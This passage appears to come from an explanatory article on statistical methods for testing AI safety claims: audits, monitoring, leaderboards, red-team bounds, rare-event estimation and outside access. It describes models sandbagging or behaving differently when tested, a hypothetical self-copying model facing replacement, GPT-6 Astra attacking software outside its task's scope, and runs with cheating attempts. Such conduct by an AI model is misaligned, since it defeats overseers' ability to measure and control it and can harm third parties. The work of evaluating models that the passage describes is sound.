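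Their main theorem rules out that case for a strong enough auditor. They call a strategy *asymptotically consistent* if, whenever a failure mode exists, the groups it selects eventually have average scores below the threshold. For such a strategy, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is true exactly when the model's null is false. This holds because an auditor can settle on failing groups only if a failure mode exists, and a consistent auditor will do so whenever one exists. With such an auditor and a large enough budget, passing the audit would show that the model has no failure mode.

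A second theorem shows that any valid test has at most a 5 per cent chance of declaring a pass before observation m, even if the model deserves one, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with her next few observations. The test can declare a failure mode at any time.

Both tests use the kind of bet described above. Suppose the threshold is 85 per cent and the auditor bets that a group's true accuracy is 60 per cent. She multiplies her money by 0.40/0.15, or 2.67, for each wrong answer and by 0.60/0.85, or 0.71, for each right one. If she is correct, she reaches $20 after about 16 questions. Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per cent takes far longer because most trials provide little information when both rates are so low.

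Zhou, Vossler and colleagues first tried the method on simulated results for GPQA's 448 science questions. They set accuracy to at least 85 per cent on biology and physics and lowered it on chemistry, to between 25 and 40 per cent in the most severe case. An automatic auditor used each result to learn which questions the model was likely to get wrong, and could make at most 250 observations. The most powerful test combined Shiryaev–Roberts restarts with stakes that adapted to the failure rate. An auditor needed only 15 to 25 observations if it was given the location of the failures in advance. When there was no failure mode, no method falsely reported one.

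They then audited a real system that extracts information about patients' housing, substance use and other social circumstances from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 per cent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. With a threshold of 83 per cent, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories, and the combination of restarts and adaptive stakes again performed best.

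In simulations, auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a failure mode. These passes were technically correct, since the models had passed those audits, but a customer could easily mistake them for evidence of reliability. A company could exploit this by hiring a weak auditor, and the theorem does not prevent it, because nobody can confirm from a finite audit that the auditor would eventually have found every failure mode. The simulated problem was also fairly easy to find, since chemistry made up 42 per cent of the questions.

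An auditor who writes her own test cases instead of sampling from real use may find a group of cases that the model fails but that makes up less than 5 per cent of what users ask. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues recommend describing such an audit as a test of the inputs she generated.

The framework also assumes that the model's scores on a given input come from one unchanging distribution, so it does not allow for an update during the audit. The test for a failure mode can still give a valid rejection if the model is updated. If every group scores above the threshold at every trial, whichever version is running, the auditor's bets remain unfavourable, so a rejection shows that at least one version had a failure mode. A pass is less reliable, because the auditor may have used most of her budget learning the weaknesses of a version that has since been replaced.

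### Who decides what counts as a failure?

An e-process requires the outcome of each trial. The phishing tester can read 100 replies a day, but a company monitoring millions of conversations has few reliable *labels*, or judgments of whether a reply was acceptable.

Timans and colleagues' method requires a label after every step but makes hardly any assumptions about how the data change. They tested it on streams of images and other data in which errors became more common. Raising an alarm whenever the observed average passed the limit caused too many false alarms. Their betting method stayed within its false alarm limit and had the shortest delays of the methods that did so.

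A tester can get more labels by having another model grade the replies, but the grader's mistakes can lead her to reject a true claim. Suppose the assistant complies with 0.5 per cent of requests and the grader wrongly flags another 2 per cent. Her bets will then reflect an apparent rate of 2.5 per cent, and she will eventually reject a true claim. If people check a random sample of the grader's verdicts, she can estimate the excess and subtract it. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build this kind of correction into a continuous test. They combine a few true labels with many automatic ones and raise an alarm when the average risk to date exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance. *CELEUS* (2026) also uses predicted scores and obtains true labels only for selected cases.

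*E-valuator*, a 2025 method for AI agents, tries to detect failure before a task ends. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a separate verifier scores the agent's work after every step. The e-process compares how probable the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one. The developer estimates those probabilities from past runs labelled as successes or failures. Because they are estimates, the guarantee is no longer exact and holds only with high probability. An update to the agent may also make estimates from old runs inaccurate for new ones.

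Other methods look for a change in the data and leave people to judge whether it is harmful. The method in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels, only a sample collected before the change. It repeatedly predicts how new text or images might differ from the old and bets on that prediction before the next item arrives. It detected shifts faster than monitors that looked for a fixed kind of difference, including in data from an AI system that writes medical notes. The guarantee on average run length holds exactly only in the limit of a very large initial sample, although samples of 30 worked well in the experiments. The guarantee also assumes that observations are independent, which successive messages in one conversation are not.

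A monitor that reacts to any change will raise alarms about harmless ones, such as more students using an assistant at exam time. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only for severe ones or for a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. This requires labelled data from before deployment. The theory also rests on an assumption that earlier versions of the paper omitted by mistake, so users should check that it holds before relying on the guarantee.

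*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) takes a Bayesian approach that requires no risk label at each step. The system predicts how the AI will interact with its surroundings and uses its prediction errors to update estimates of the risk from the data, hardware and model. Its false alarm guarantees depend on assumptions about how these hidden risks produce the observed behaviour. A modest number of labelled trials is easier to defend in a dispute over whether a company broke a stated limit, because both sides can inspect the replies.

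### Leaderboards that update

Public leaderboards rank models by average benchmark score, and organisers often add new runs. A person is peeking if they check the ranking after every run and announce a winner as soon as one model pulls ahead.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents BB-EDGE, a method that prevents this. It runs an e-process for each direction of each comparison, such as "model A has a higher average than model B", and limits the chance of ever certifying a false advantage anywhere on the leaderboard. It leaves pairs without enough evidence unranked.

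Two models with equal average scores can have different strengths. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and model A is 20 percentage points more likely than model B to answer the first correctly but 20 points less likely to answer the second correctly. A bettor who backs A only on the first question will profit, although neither model is better overall. Gao, Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their type of test, each question's stake must be proportional to its weight in the average. The same restriction applies to the phishing tester when she tests an average over time, so she must keep her stake constant.

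Researchers ran ten open models 20 times on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the models ranked differently than they did when all the runs were combined. The BB-EDGE method certified 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two runs, whereas the fastest rival method with the same guarantee needed six. BB-EDGE placed Granite-4.1-8B above Phi-4, although their scores differed by only 0.7 percentage points. It no longer certified that result when the researchers required an advantage of more than 1 point.

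Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use similar mathematics to score one new model without asking every question. They calculate a *confidence sequence*, a running confidence interval that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They also use earlier models' answers to predict which questions will be most informative. On some datasets, choosing questions at random worked better than using these predictions, so a selection rule may not save the tester money.

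Unlike the test of the phishing claim, BB-EDGE requires every run to come from the same distribution. A new random seed for each run does not ensure independence, since a provider might return stored answers. If a leaderboard lists a model by an alias and the provider updates the model after the tenth run, the later runs test a different model. A certified advantage may then belong to a version that users can no longer access. The organiser should list fixed versions and start a new entry for each update.

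## Testing claims that a model cannot or will not do something

Developers often justify releasing a model by claiming that it cannot do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack, or that it will not help a user who wants to do it. One documented success disproves the claim that a model cannot do something, but no number of failures is enough to prove it. To conclude from failed tests that the model lacks the ability, a tester must also make assumptions about her methods, and most disputes about dangerous abilities are about those assumptions.

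### What "can" means

A program that chose every word at random might, by extraordinary luck, print a correct proof, but nobody would say that it can do mathematics. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use a similar example to argue that an ability requires reliable success. On their definition, a model can do X if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. The conditions include the prompt and the way the software draws tokens, so failure with one prompt does not show that the model cannot do X.

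A model "tries" to do X, in the sense used here, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This does not assume that the model has intentions. A tester can check whether a model is trying to do something by changing the input. Suppose she asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57. If it is adding, it should answer 58 when she replaces 23 with 24, and still answer 57 when she writes "plus" instead of "+". A model would fail the first check if it had been told to answer 57 to every question, or if it had memorised the answers to a benchmark.

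The tester then discards the outputs in which the model wasn't trying and counts successes among the rest. A refusal to write malicious software is therefore no evidence that the model is unable to write it. Three different situations can produce the same lack of harmful output:

| Situation | What happens | What the tester would find |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | It tries and fails | It still fails with better prompts, better tools and some further training |
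| The model has the ability but does not use it | It refuses or does something else | It succeeds with a different prompt or after a little further training |
| A safeguard blocks the result | The model succeeds, but a filter stops its output | It succeeds when the developer turns the filter off |

Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things and leaves the underlying ability in place, since a suitable prompt or a little further training can often bring the behavior back. A perfect filter would also leave the model's ability intact, though the model and filter together would lack it. The claim "this service cannot do X" may therefore be true even when "this version cannot do X" is false, which matters if someone steals the weights.

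Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model counts as able to do X if it would succeed if it tried, even if safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever make it try. Harding and Sharadin accept that this seems wrong, and suggest adding a requirement that some action leading to X be practically available to the model. They also suggest measuring how much further training it takes to bring out an ability. A regulator may find that measure more useful than a yes-or-no answer, because it shows how much work an attacker would have to do.

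A claim that a model "will not" do something is about its *propensity*, which *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines as a behavioural tendency. For example, a model may know how to explain making a weapon but consistently decline to do so.

Claims about the most dangerous acts should state a maximum rate at which the model does them, because reliability is too high a standard. A model that produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts doesn't do so reliably, but that may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying and can tell which attempt worked.

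### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate she cannot reject at the 95 per cent level is the value u for which that probability is 5 per cent:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this limit is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ten failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, and 300 are consistent with a rate of up to about 1 per cent. The last column of the table applies each limit to a service that receives a million such requests a day.

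| Attempts, all failures | Highest rate still compatible | Successes a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. They also apply only to requests like the ones in the test. If 1 in 1,000 of the service's million daily requests is of that kind, a rate of 1 per cent means 10 successes a day.

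*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight collections of test prompts. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, limits the rate to at most about 1 in 174. A clean result on the largest collection, which has 2,100 prompts, would limit the rate to at most about 1 in 701. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would get a clean result on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time.

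The real limits are looser, because many prompts in such collections are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The limit then rises from 0.57 per cent to roughly 2 per cent.

The strength of the evidence from a clean result depends on the harm rates being compared. Kaur compares an unsafe model with one whose harm rate is half as high. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the safer model by about 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because both models would probably produce a clean result.

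One harmful reply in 520 also favours the safer model in the first comparison, since the unsafe model should have produced about five. The same result can refute the claim that a model never gives harmful replies and still support the claim that it gives them less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Estimating events too rare to observe

Three million attempts are too many for most tests, but some failures appear only after thousands. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without tricks to get round the models' safety training. When the software always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74 per cent. For Olmo-3-7B,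 the safest model, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

An automatic judge decided which replies were harmful, and its errors matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless replies would flag at least one reply to 63 per cent of the requests even if every reply were harmless.

Angell and colleagues then estimated the rates with far fewer samples, using *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies common, drew replies from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration. If P(x) is the probability of reply x under the original model, Q(x) its probability under the altered one, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is

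estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ_i h(x_i) × P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries. The altered model gives one half the time, and each harmful reply is 5,000 times as likely as before. In 500 replies from the altered model, the tester sees about 250 harmful ones and counts each as 1/5,000. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 1 in 10,000. If she had drawn 500 replies from the original model instead, she would have had a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful ones. In the experiments, the method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

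The method works only if the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can, and in practice it must produce them often enough. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem that otherwise arises *under-coverage*. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are in French and the altered model hardly ever writes French. Most samples will then contain no harmful French replies, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. Occasionally a sample will contain such a reply with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high. The estimates are right on average, but any single one is probably too low, which makes the model look safer than it is.

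*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and periodically shifts the sampling effort towards partial replies that look more likely to end in the rare event. This should help least when nothing early in a reply indicates whether it will end that way.

Both methods estimate the risk of a given request, but a service also has to worry about the worst request it will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict this from a small test set. They estimate each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest of these probabilities rise as the number of requests grows. If Q(n) is the probability that only 1 in n requests exceeds, they assume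 that for large n

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

and estimate the constants b and c from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose 1 request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and 1 in 1,000 has one of at least 10^−3. A tenfold increase in requests has multiplied the exponent by three quarters. The next two increases should bring it to −2.25 and then −1.69, so the worst of 100,000 requests should produce the behaviour about 2 per cent of the time, although nothing in a test of 1,000 came near that.

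Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts of the worst request's risk were too low 34 per cent of the time. Accuracy within a factor of ten is good enough to warn a developer, but not to show that a model meets a strict limit. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar distinction between anticipating when failures will emerge at scale and estimating the probability of one particular event. The forecasts also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which won't hold for attackers who learn from their failures. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests.

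### "It failed our tests, so it is below the danger threshold"

Developers set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and promise extra precautions if a model crosses one. They usually can't test the dangerous act itself, so they test safer *proxy tasks* that require similar skills. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers who rely on such tests should have to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. The argument from failed tests to safety needs at least four premises:

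1. The testers' methods would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
2. A system that can do the dangerous thing can also do the proxy tasks.
3. The model did not hold back.
4. The deployed system is no more capable than the tested one.

If each of the four premises independently had a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent. If one were false, the model might still be safe, but the tests would not have shown that it was. The premises are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described, and a developer can check each one separately.

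#### Adequate elicitation

The first premise often fails for ordinary reasons. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games by turning on two settings, so a tester using the old harness would have badly underestimated the model. The developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, and Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving them a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They think this might justify the premise when the concern is people misusing the model. The premise is harder to justify when the concern is a model acting on its own, because the testers would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

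The best check is a *positive control*, here a reference model that is known to have the ability. If the testers' methods fail on that model, their failure on the new one is no comfort. Let q₁ be the probability that a complete testing campaign succeeds against a dangerous model, and q₀ the probability that it reports a success against a safe one. After one failed campaign,

new odds of danger = old odds × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)

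In Kaur's example, a campaign with rates of 90 and 10 per cent cuts the odds of danger to a ninth. If the rates are 90 and 85 per cent, it cuts them only to two thirds, because the campaign reports success for nearly every model. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never publish these rates.

The formula counts each campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one. A second trial requires someone else to start from the beginning. If the auditor was weak, a failed campaign also provides little evidence that the model cannot or will not do something.

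#### Representative tasks

A proxy task is valid only if success at it is *necessary* for success at the dangerous task. Suppose the proxy task is to write attack software from scratch. A model that fails might still attack a network by combining tools it finds online, so its failure would be weak evidence that it cannot carry out an attack. Barnett and Thiergart think experts could justify this premise for human attackers if they understand the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers do. They see no way yet to justify it for autonomous systems, which might find routes nobody considered.

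Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reports that Marius Hobbhahn, director of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks making a test more scientifically rigorous often makes it less realistic. Multiple-choice questions are easy to repeat and score, but they are only a proxy for the abilities that testers want to measure.

Kaur compared two collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On a measure of shared vocabulary, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real requests. This shows that the test prompts do not represent ordinary use. They could still represent attacks well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

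The gap can be even wider for claims that a model *will not* do something. Some tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that reads, in a few tidy paragraphs, that its developer will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would have to piece the facts together from e-mails, chat messages and files, and could act on them with real tools. A "no" is evidence about how the model answers such questions, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence on how well these answers predict an agent's behaviour is still preliminary.

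The best check is to run the whole agent, with its tools, in a realistic environment where it can do no damage, and to have experts in the field look for ways to reach the dangerous result without passing the proxy tasks.

#### No holding back

Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. A model might score lower than it could on a test of dangerous abilities, or behave better during a test than it would in real use. Either result would look the same as one from a model that lacks those abilities or behaves just as well in real use.

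Running more trials doesn't solve this problem, because the zero-failure limit assumes that each attempt is a separate chance for the ability to appear. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises this one, the tester learns about as much from 10,000 failures as from one. A positive control is also less useful, because the reference model may not hold back in the same way. Kaur warns that the reference model's success rate would then make the test look better than it is.

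A better check is to briefly train a copy of the model on similar tasks with known answers. If its score rises sharply after very little training, the ability was probably there already. The tester can also compare the score with the model's results on related tasks that seem harmless, and look for differences between its behaviour in tests and in real use. None of these checks is conclusive. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart considered it unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers had brought out all of a model's autonomous abilities.

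#### The deployed system

Even a perfect test of one version of a model does not cover the tools and software that people add later. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore argues that developers who call a model safe because it is unable to cause a catastrophe should demonstrate a large margin of safety. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever software surrounds it, but a model that is almost capable of causing one might become capable with better tools.

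The developer has to estimate how large the margin should be. If new tools had at most tripled earlier models' success rates on similar tasks, a model would need to score below a third of the threshold. Even that might not be enough, since a change of harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at low reasoning effort from 17.5 to 98 per cent, more than a fivefold increase. The best check is to test the system customers will receive, try the strongest available tools as well, and repeat the test after any change that could add to the system's abilities.

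### Safe until shown dangerous, or dangerous until shown safe

The four premises determine whether a test measures the right thing, and the choice of null hypothesis determines who benefits when the result is unclear. The null hypothesis is that the rate of dangerous successes is at most the threshold under "safe until shown dangerous", and at least the threshold under "dangerous until shown safe".

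Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent, the tester makes 300 independent attempts, and she limits the false alarm rate to 5 per cent. The two rules give these decisions:

| Successes in 300 attempts | Safe until shown dangerous | Dangerous until shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Release | Release |
| 1 to 6 | Release | Hold back |
| 7 or more | Hold back | Hold back |

The 5 per cent limit applies to a different error in each column. Under the first rule, it limits the chance of holding back a model within the threshold, and under the second, the chance of releasing a model at or above it. Under each rule, the chance of the other error depends on the size of the test. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent, twice the threshold, has a 61 per cent chance of release under the first rule and a 0.2 per cent chance under the second. But the second rule would hold back a model with a true rate of 0.5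 per cent, half the threshold, 78 per cent of the time.

As with tests of whether an update did harm, a developer gains from a small test under the first rule and from a large one under the second. With ten attempts, a model with a true rate of 20 per cent would qualify for release more than a third of the time under the first rule, while no model could qualify under the second. Hobbhahn told Pillay that laboratories have perverse incentives because "the less issues they find, the better".

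Courts also have to decide which side carries the burden of proof. *Causality and Association* (2007) compares the null hypothesis of no causal link with the defendant's position in a lawsuit, since the plaintiff normally has to prove that the defendant caused the harm. But courts can shift the burden, as in *Ybarra v Spangard*, where a surgical team had to explain the actions that had caused an injury. There is a similar argument for asking a developer to prove that its model is safe, because the developer has the weights, the logs and the money for tests.

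The case for "safe until shown dangerous" is that nobody can test every prompt, and delaying a harmless model deprives people of something useful. A demand for proof may also be impossible to meet. Kaur calculates that if a tester can run at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result cannot halve the odds of danger when the harm rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A regulator who accepted only failed tests as evidence would have to hold back every model, however safe.

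The case for "dangerous until shown safe" is that developers can correct a mistaken delay but may be unable to undo a mistaken release. Kaur points to medicine, where regulators once took the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After disasters such as thalidomide, they required trials large enough to detect harm. Barnett and Thiergart want development of high-risk systems to stop unless the developer can justify its assumptions with very high confidence. They also believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule would in effect halt development of some systems. Opponents would object that this makes the rule a ban rather than a test, while supporters would say that halting such systems is its purpose.

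Kaur proposes setting the standard of proof by how bad each error would be. If releasing a dangerous model is L times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the model only when the odds of danger are at most 1 to L. If L is 100 and the odds start out even, a clean result has to cut the odds of danger by a factor of 100. At this standard, the tester needs 915 trials to distinguish a harm rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01 per cent from 0.005 per cent.

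If the odds of danger were already 1 to 100 before the test, the same rule would allow release without any test. People who agree on the statistics may therefore disagree about the null hypothesis because they disagree about how likely the danger was before the test or how bad it would be. For severe, irreversible harms, "dangerous until shown safe" seems the better choice, provided that the developer may offer evidence besides failed tests.

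### Two results that depend on the null hypothesis

Kaur examines a result from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, released in 2023. Of 328 held-out prompts, four produced a reply that counted as more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic did not present this as a test against a threshold, but suppose a regulator had set one at 2 per cent of prompts.

Claude 2 had 4 flagged prompts out of 328, a rate of 1.2 per cent, which is below the threshold. Under "safe until shown dangerous", it passes, because it would have needed 12 or more flagged prompts to fail. Under "dangerous until shown safe", it fails, because a model at the threshold would produce four or fewer about 21 per cent of the time. It would have needed two or fewer to pass. For any count from 3 to 11, the result depends on which null hypothesis is used.

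The regulator would also have to decide whether to count prompts or replies. Anthropic drew five replies to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the four cases are flagged prompts. If each flagged prompt had between one and five harmful replies, the rate per reply was between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent. Kaur points out that users receive replies, so the unpublished number of harmful replies matters more to them.

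METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how a premise, in this case how to score cheating attempts, can determine whether the choice of null hypothesis matters. Suppose the danger threshold had been a time horizon of 100 hours. With cheating attempts counted as failures, the 95 per cent interval was 5 to 40 hours, so the model would have passed under either null hypothesis. With those attempts discarded from the same set of runs, the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours, so the model would have passed under "safe until shown dangerous" but failed under "dangerous until shown safe".

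## What people without full access can test

Some of the best tests for a dangerous ability, such as switching off a filter or briefly training a copy of the model, require the developer's permission. Most people who doubt a developer's claim can use only the public product. They can still test many claims, but which ones depends on what the developer lets them see and change.

### Seven kinds of access

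In each row of the table, the tester has one kind of access and nothing else.

| Access | A claim she can test | A claim she cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | "In November ChatGPT complied with at most 1 in 100 of these requests." | "The snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 complies with at most 1 in 100." The app may switch versions. |
| Programming interface (API) | "This snapshot complies with at most 1 in 100 at default settings." | "This model is unable to write attack software." A refusal or a filter may hide the ability. |
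| Token probabilities | "The chance that this reply opens with 'Sure' is below 1 in 10,000." | "A little further training would not remove the model's refusals." |
| Fine-tuning (further training on her own examples) | "Training on these 500 examples leaves the compliance rate below 1 in 100." | "The model would still refuse if the provider removed its filters." |
| A version with safeguards off | "Without filters, this version completes the attack in at least half its runs." | "Customers can use the product to complete the attack." |
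| Weights | "This version still gets the score its developer published two years ago." | "The benchmark's questions were not in the training data." |
| Training data | "None of the benchmark's questions appears word for word in the training data." | "The finished model complies with at most 1 in 100 of these requests." |

The kinds of access lower in the table don't include everything above them. For example, someone who has a model's weights can't use them to test ChatGPT, because she doesn't have ChatGPT's system prompt, filters or routing.

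In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use three broader categories of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as token probabilities, and some fine-tuning. White-box access covers the whole model. Access to a version with its safeguards off still counts as black-box, since the evaluator only sends prompts and reads replies.

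Deeper access can also reduce the number of trials a tester needs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an opening that occurs once in 10,000 replies, she must request about 30,000 replies. If the API returns the probability of that opening, she can get it from a single reply. But she learns only how replies begin, and must still sample whole replies to find out how many contain a usable phishing e-mail.

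Some safety claims concern what happens after someone alters the model. In October 2026 AISI assessed training-data filtering as a safeguard for open-weight protein models. It found that the filtering was effective but might not withstand fine-tuning, a weakness that prompts alone could not have revealed.

### One name, several systems

Providers can give two people different systems under one name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can refuse more requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. This could spoil the phishing test, because the provider could flag a tester who sends 500 requests for phishing e-mails.

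Suppose the assistant complies with 2 per cent of requests from an ordinary account. After 100 requests the provider flags the tester, and compliance falls to 0.5 per cent. If she sends 500 requests, she should expect 2 compliant replies from the first 100 and 2 from the other 400, a rate of 0.8 per cent. She would probably report no breach of the 1 per cent limit, although the rate for ordinary users is twice the limit. To detect the change, she could spread the requests over several accounts and check whether compliance falls as each account sends more.

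Testers with special access can end up testing a different version of a model from the one ordinary customers use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for vetted defenders, many of whom had faced high refusal rates. A defender's results with GPT-5.6-Cyber would not show what an ordinary customer can get from GPT-5.6 Sol.

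A single document can include results for both the model and the service. OpenAI ran Astra's main tests on challenging prompts without system-level safeguards, so those results describe the model. It left the protections for users under 18 on when it tested them, so those results are closer to describing the service. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol don't necessarily mean that one is a mistake.

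### AISI's tests with safeguards off

As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off developers' filters to measure what a model can do. It acknowledges that the public does not get models with the filters off.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes AISI's pre-release test of GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, the model completed an attack on software outside its task's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

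To estimate the rate in the same task with the classifiers on, one would need another number:

rate with classifiers = rate without classifiers × share of attacks the classifiers miss

The rate falls to about 0.3 per cent if they miss 1 attack in 100, but only to about 15 per cent if they miss half. AISI's test could not measure what share of attacks they miss.

The rate without classifiers might also be different outside the simulation. According to AISI, the main limitation is that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission to attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused permission.

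A second test, in December, measured ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 successes in 12 independent runs rule out a success rate below about 78 per cent at the 95 per cent level, but only under AISI's conditions.

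Several of those conditions made the attack easier than it would be for a customer attacking a real company:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- No security team was watching the network, although automated protection was running.
- AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly in the simulation.
- A faulty router setting let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into.

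Other conditions may have held the models back. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the test without internet access. AISI also thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI regards the results it got as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

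*OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, includes OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model had stricter safeguards. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that customers can carry out the attack, but it does not address the concern that someone might steal the weights or get round the safeguards. OpenAI could make its defence testable by predicting how often the released product would complete the attack and letting AISI run Zero Energy with the safeguards on.

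### Rerunning, reanalysing and replicating

An outsider can check a published result in three ways. She can *rerun* the test by sending new requests to the same version under the same conditions. She can *reanalyse* the result by regrading or recounting the original replies. She can *replicate* the finding by running the test on another version to see whether the result recurs.

The right check depends on the suspected fault. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a misconfiguration. If a misconfiguration affects only the grading, someone with the stored replies can regrade them to correct the score. If the model ran with the wrong settings, the replies themselves are wrong and the evaluation must be rerun.

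Replicating a test on a later version of a model gives poor evidence about the original version. Suppose a tester counts 12 compliant replies in 500, and a critic counts 3 in 500 on the next version. If the two versions had the same rate of compliance, a gap that large would occur only about 3 per cent of the time. The first count could still be correct, because the provider may have improved the model. If the critic also finds about 12, she has evidence that the problem extends beyond one version.

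Outsiders usually can't rerun a test once the model is retired. Reanalysis remains possible as long as somebody keeps adequate records, and replication remains possible as long as there are other versions to test. Tests of a claim about a service become impossible to rerun even sooner. Nobody can send new requests to "ChatGPT in November 2026" after that month ends, even if every version it used is still on sale.

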